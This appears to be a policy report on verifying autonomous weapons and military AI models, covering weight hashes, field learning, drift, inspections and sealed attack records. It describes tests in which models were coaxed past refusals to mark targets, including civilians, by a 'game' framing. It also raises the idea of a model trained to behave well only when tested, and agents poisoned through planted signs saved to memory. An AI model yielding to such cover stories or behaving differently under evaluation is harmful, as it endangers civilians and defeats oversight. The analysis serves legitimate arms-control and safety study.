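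*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the independent tester Vals AI, describes three exercises in which models marked targets in drone pictures, surveyed a battlefield for people, and picked out targets in satellite images. According to *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), the tests covered 14 models from eight developers. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half identified targets as soon as the testers asked, and almost all did once the testers said the task was for a game.

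For the first half, the study shows that a constraint was missing more than that one failed. The models that refused at first provide the evidence that constraints can fail. Their weights stayed the same, and only the stated purpose of the pictures changed. A model can do little to check a stated purpose, so its refusal is only as reliable as the information people give it.

In the battlefield survey, a strike followed each report that people were visible, and the model then received a picture of the result. Most models continued the task. In the drone pictures, they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In the satellite images, many marked an elementary school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran. An American strike had hit the school in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians.

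Vals AI didn't measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in a real weapon. Most of the drone scenes were artificial, and some models may have detected this, which would make their compliance less alarming. The testers also didn't ask for decisions to strike, which models typically refuse to make. An army might want a model that identifies targets without refusing, as the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests, but no lawful user wants one that marks ambulances as targets.

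An owner can therefore test a model's refusals under many cover stories, but an intact weights file doesn't guarantee that those refusals will stay the same. A separate run-time monitor should enforce any limit that has to hold whatever inputs the model receives.

### Learning and remembering in the field

So far the weights have stayed fixed. If a drone adjusts its own weights after each flight, the approved hash no longer matches after the first flight. If 5,000 drones each learned separately, the fleet would soon have 5,000 different models, and the verifier would have no reference value for any of them.

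The owner can respond by freezing the model, approving each change, or accepting some drift. Regulators and researchers have taken all three positions.

The 2024 machine learning guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency covers models that stay fixed after approval, but not those that learn in operation. Freezing a model keeps its hash meaningful for the system's whole life, and is probably the right default for anything armed. But a frozen recogniser performs worse as new decoys appear, and no check reports a fault.

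The US Department of Defense takes the second position. Besides retesting, its directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, target sets, operating environments or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The operating environment and enemy countermeasures lie outside the weapon, so an approval can lapse because of changes that a hash would not detect.

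A UN group of government experts, the CCW GGE LAWS, has drafted a similar rule for international use. Under its *Rolling Text* (2025), states would ensure that an autonomous weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records some concern about the word "significantly". The concern is understandable, because the draft clause doesn't specify who decides what is significant, or whether ten small changes count as one large one. Without a qualifier of this kind, however, a drone might need permission to change its search route around a hill.

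In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. None of this is binding yet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the November 2026 talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

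Accepting drift is easiest to defend when someone has set limits on it. Phan and colleagues would let a neural controller retrain in the field because a simpler controller can take over if it errs. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan of future changes along with the device. If the agency approves the plan, it approves a range of models instead of a single fixed one, and the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically.

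The bounds have to refer to the approved model. Suppose a drone may adopt a nightly update only if the new model labels at least 99.5% of a fixed set of test pictures the same way as the previous night's. Each step looks harmless, but the differences can add up:

largest possible change after 60 nights = 60 × 0.5% = 30%

Comparing every update with the original instead would limit the total to 0.5%, or whatever figure the owner chose. An attacker could still aim for changes that the test pictures don't reveal.

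A drone fleet can get most of the benefit of learning without any aircraft changing its own model. Developers retrain one shared model on recordings the drones bring back, much as the Ukrainian teams already do against new camouflage. This is slower than learning in flight, but the fleet has only one reference hash at a time.

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights are frozen if its memory can still be written to. The agent might read a sign planted by an attacker on Monday, save the content as a note, and act on the note on Thursday, after the attacker has removed the sign. If drones share their notes, one drone's mistake spreads to the whole group. Erasing the memory after each mission prevents this, but also deletes anything useful the agent learned. An owner who wants to keep the notes could have the system record the source of each one and have a person approve any that will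 carry over to the next mission, which is feasible for twenty notes a day but not for twenty thousand.

### The same weights in a different place

Even with honest inputs, correct orders and an empty memory, a model can go wrong because the world around it has changed. Part of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a recogniser flags 95% of the army trucks it sees and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The results of using it depend on which trucks are on the road:

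| Place | Army trucks, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Civilian trucks wrongly flagged | Civilian share of flagged trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 900 | 855 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Town | 20 | 19 | About 20 | About half |

The model's accuracy on each kind of truck is the same in both places. On the front line nearly every truck it flags is military, but in the town half of the trucks it flags are not. An officer can cause this change just by moving the search zone with a properly signed mission file.

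The error rates usually change as well. A network trained on summer pictures may do badly in snow, and nobody can collect examples of every situation in a war. Khlaaf argues that generative AI's inability to handle novel scenarios raises serious doubts about its military use, with or without human supervision. This argument may be too sweeping for a narrow task in familiar terrain, where testers can measure a model's performance. It is a stronger objection to using one model in many places. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more environments.

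Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, the Department of Defense requires officials to verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its environment, its data inputs and the way people use it. A drone unit could do part of this by having people label a sample of each week's images and comparing their labels with the model's. If the labels start to diverge, the owner has to restrict where the drone flies or replace the weights. A rule that the weights must never change would prevent the owner from correcting the model.

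A system's behaviour can change dangerously while its software stays the same, even without machine learning. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The GAO found that the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at a time. A small timing error grew the longer it ran, until the radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place. A hash check would have passed, because the battery was running its approved program. The Army had already written a corrected version, which reached Dhahran the next day.

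## Showing other states that a system is unaltered

American investigators could find out what software the Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running because the battery belonged to their own army. A foreign government checking another country's weapons has much less access. The country it suspects of altering the system also controls the hardware, holds the signing keys and decides who gets physical access.

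Most of the protections described so far serve a system's owner, but here the owner is the party that other states need to check. Suppose two countries agree that their armed drones will attack only on a person's command. If one of them secretly writes software that needs no command, signs it and loads it, secure boot will accept it on every drone. Remote attestation doesn't help the other country much, because the owner chooses the chip that signs the report and can tamper with it in its own laboratory for as long as it likes.

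An ally that buys the drones has a different problem, because it has the machines but the seller wrote their software and may still hold the cryptographic keys.

### After the inspectors leave

A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different control software. Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the drone passed, they could quickly upload different software. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

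The depot in an earlier example needed three hours to send a 270 MB model to 5,000 drones. If inspectors left at noon, the whole fleet could be running a different model by three o'clock. By contrast, a country that cheats on a missile treaty has to build extra missiles and hide them from satellites. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) makes a similar comparison with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which on-site inspection worked well. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a weapon uses a particular model.

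In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a narrower inspection that leaves most of the software secret. The owner divides the drone's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which they may not. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. They then examine the part that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if commands to fire can come only from a person's controls, not from a quarantine zone.

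The inspectors also keep a hash of the code they examined and compute it again on the next visit. This exposes a change that is still there when they return, but not one that the owner reversed before the visit. Mittelsteadt suggests that a device on the drone could compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it. That would be better, provided the owner can't feed the device a stored copy of the permitted code while the drone runs something else. An army might also object to a drone that keeps transmitting.

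The inspectors have to trust that the connections they see are the only ones, and the owner has to trust that the open zones reveal nothing important. Mittelsteadt calls his proposals "a list of possibilities, not answers" and expects many existing systems would need a redesign.

He also suggests that inspectors look for specialised AI chips, which they could do without reading any code. He acknowledges that this test is imprecise, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run the model on a small drone.

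### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the host can't let them learn how the warhead is built. The usual solution is an information barrier, which takes a detailed radiation measurement inside a closed system and shows the inspectors only a pass or fail result.

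Both sides then have to trust the equipment. The host needs to know that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors need to know that it isn't rigged to pass a fake. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note that each side will typically want to be the last to handle it. They propose that the two sides design the equipment together and build several identical copies. The host would check all the copies. The inspectors would then pick one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to examine.

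Suppose there are ten copies and the host has rigged five. If the inspectors take one home, the chance that they use a rigged copy and examine a clean one is:

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%

If inspectors take three copies home, the host's chance of success is at most 13%, however many copies it rigs. This assumes that laboratory examination always exposes rigging and that nobody swaps the chosen copy before the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding the copies could be cumbersome and expensive, and that little is understood about how random selection works in practice.

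Norway and the United Kingdom jointly built an information barrier that checks whether the ratio of two types of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. They tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), says the barrier works in a laboratory but stresses that it is a research tool and that there are several obstacles to operational use.

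Their joint exercise in 2010 was less encouraging. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and the hosts wouldn't give them plans of the building or describe how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would be reliable, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

Both sides must also trust the electronics in an information barrier. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), hidden functions in those electronics could leak secrets to the inspectors or let fake warheads pass inspection. One way to avoid this is never to record the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a method in an experiment that compared objects using neutrons.

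If the reference warhead would add 400 counts to one detector, the host secretly loads that detector with 600 beforehand, so that a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host loads every other detector to reach 1,000 as well. The inspectors see the same number everywhere and learn nothing about the design, while a fake produces uneven totals. The inspectors decide which set of loaded detectors goes with which object, so the host can't prepare a special set for the fake. They still need at least one reference warhead that they believe is real, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile.

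Researchers have also tried simpler electronics. The method in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses analog circuits because nobody can fully inspect the tiny components of a modern digital chip. The method distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake. Digital computers from the 1980s are easier to check than modern ones, but inspectors would still have to verify their software. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) says that authenticating inspection equipment "remains an open problem in arms control".

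Secrets are easier to protect when verifying an AI model than when verifying a warhead, because two countries can compare hashes of a model's weights without either seeing the weights. It is harder to confirm that the hash came from the memory the drone actually uses, and the drone's computer is the kind of modern digital hardware that warhead researchers are trying to avoid. Seals are also less useful for drones than for warheads, because a drone can receive new software by radio with every seal intact.

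The inspectors also need a reference model that they know is permitted, but the owner could give them one trained to behave well in tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive when it detects that researchers are watching.

### A sealed record of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) assumes a treaty that bans fully autonomous attacks but allows remotely controlled ones. It proposes that countries prove after each attack that a person ordered it, which avoids the need to inspect the software.

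The operator's console records the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The country keeps this record. A "glass box" at the console, whose hardware and software are open to both sides, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command. It sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The times have to satisfy:

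time of command at the console < time of firing at the weapon

An international organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections. If it later has doubts about an attack, it asks the country for the full record and checks it against the hash. Altmann suggests waiting some months, so that the record is no longer useful to the enemy. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the same basic idea to tracking warheads. A country commits to its data and can later prove that it hasn't changed the data.

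The organisation could also check attacks at random. Suppose a country carries out 10,000 attacks in a year and lets the computer decide in 100 of them. If the organisation asks for 300 records, its chance of picking at least one of the 100 is:

1 − (1 − 100/10,000)^300 ≈ 95%

Checking a false record may not reveal that it is false, because the hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since the attack, not that it was true at the time. A country could have an operator press the button on camera while the software made the decision. It would have to stage this convincingly for each of the 100 attacks, before knowing which ones anyone would ask about. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge.

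The organisation has to trust the glass boxes and make sure that every armed drone has one. The country has to trust that the hashes reveal nothing and that the organisation will protect any records it receives. The proposal's main advantage is that nobody has to trust what the drone reports about its own software, but it does not show whether the model has changed. An operator could approve in good faith an attack on a vehicle that an altered model had labelled a tank, although Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough raw information to judge without the machine's help.

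In 2013 they called the scheme a "conceptual sketch". In 2024 Altmann thought the technology would not be a major obstacle, since armies already record their remote attacks. But he thought the scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how countries might cheat. It also needs separate rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. This is a large gap because many of the strike drones in Ukraine are of this kind.

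Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that doesn't need the owner's cooperation. Investigators could examine wrecked drones for flight logs, video and software. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous. Hundreds of drones reacting together to events, or reacting faster than people can, would also suggest autonomy. He acknowledges that encryption and self-destruct devices may thwart investigators. The wreck also usually ends up with the enemy, who has a motive to alter it, so a neutral investigator would need to know where it had been since the crash.

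### Counting chips and questioning staff

Most of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that there are no hidden data centres. The RAND working paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually do the whole job:

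| Layer | What it examines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | One side may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
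| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers to questions | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but an owner could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise find that many of the ideal tools aren't yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Verification would then require less new technology, but it would depend more on the host's willingness to let inspectors in.

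Drones fall outside this work because a drone's recognition model needs far less computing than the rules are designed to detect, and changing its target list needs almost none. The staff-based checks might work better for drones, because a country that secretly fitted 5,000 of them with autonomous software would need programmers, testers and technicians, any of whom could disclose it.

In the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US government laboratory, write that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring neutrons, but a model gives off no equivalent signal.

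Fujimoto and Benz propose that countries agree on which parts of a military system to share for inspection, such as the weights, code, training data and logs, under terms that protect secrets. They also propose that countries jointly monitor the computing power used for military AI. Each country would have to trust the monitoring equipment and believe that its rivals had declared all their military computing. The monitoring proposal depends on a link between computing power and danger, which Fujimoto and Benz present as a hypothesis for others to test. That link seems plausible for a large model that advises generals, but much less so for a recogniser on a computer the size of a bar of soap.

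They describe arms control as not ready for these systems and suggest that it may be too early for formal limits. In the meantime, countries could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

### The case against, and what partial checks can do

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, doubts that any of this can enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), he explains that a person's control over a modern weapon comes down to a switch, probably a digital one. To cheat, a country only has to let the software close that switch, which he calls "simplicity itself". Preventing this would take extremely detailed design information and very intrusive inspections, which he says countries won't allow and which would be "next to impossible" to carry out anyway. Altmann notes that a US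 government commission on AI reached a similar conclusion about what is possible today, though it recommended looking for technical solutions.

Supporters of verification reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Even a weaker check may deter a country that can't tell whether it would be caught. Gubrud and Altmann add that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale.

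The reply is convincing for new weapons but less convincing for an existing fleet. If a country has already prepared and tested the software, perhaps in simulation, three hours' warning is too short for anyone to respond. Partial checks are better at discouraging routine cheating over months or years, when wrecks, witnesses and odd records can accumulate.

Countries do sign agreements without strong checks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that countries regularly respect some of these, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers, while many of them think they need autonomy. The trend is also unfavourable. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent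 verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Kendall would instead hold people accountable for unlawful attacks, whatever weapon they used. He suggests that a designated official test each system and verify that it complies with the law. A court would still need to know what software the weapon was running and who ordered the attack. Sealed records would help establish who gave the order, so Gubrud and Altmann's scheme could be useful even to someone who opposes the ban it was meant to support. Altmann suggests that countries could start using such records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

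### The F-35 and its rumoured kill switch

In March 2025 the United States halted military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Rumours then spread that it could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* reports that Canada, which had ordered 88 of the jets, faced calls to reconsider. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, put the contract under review, and Portugal's defence minister also expressed doubts about buying the aircraft. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* notes that neither mentioned a kill switch.

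On 7 March the Swiss defence department denied that anyone could remotely control or block the aircraft, and said that Switzerland could use its weapons in its own defence without anyone's consent. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reports that the Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch", and traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

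TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that no evidence of a kill switch has appeared, but that the United States has other ways to limit what a buyer can do. The jets depend on a worldwide supply of spare parts and on software support. A country cut off from both could still fly its jets the next day, but the fleet would gradually become less useful.

A buyer that wanted more than the seller's denial would need the source code, so that it could rebuild the program and compare it with the delivered copy, as US Air Force analysts do with nuclear software. Few sellers would share the source code of a system like the F-35, which has millions of lines of it.

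For later changes, the important question for a buyer is whose signature the machine accepts:

| Signature the machine requires | Can the seller approve a change alone? | Can the buyer approve a change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |
| Either | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer's | No | Yes |

Requiring both signatures protects the buyer from an unwanted update, but the seller can still refuse to sign a fix. A buyer that expects to retrain a drone's recognition model every week during a war should insist on a key of its own, and on the data and tools for retraining. The seller may then worry about what the buyer changes. If the seller made it a condition of sale that the drones never attack without a person's approval, it would have to check whether the buyer had kept that limit, and, like a rival government, it could not rely on a single inspection.
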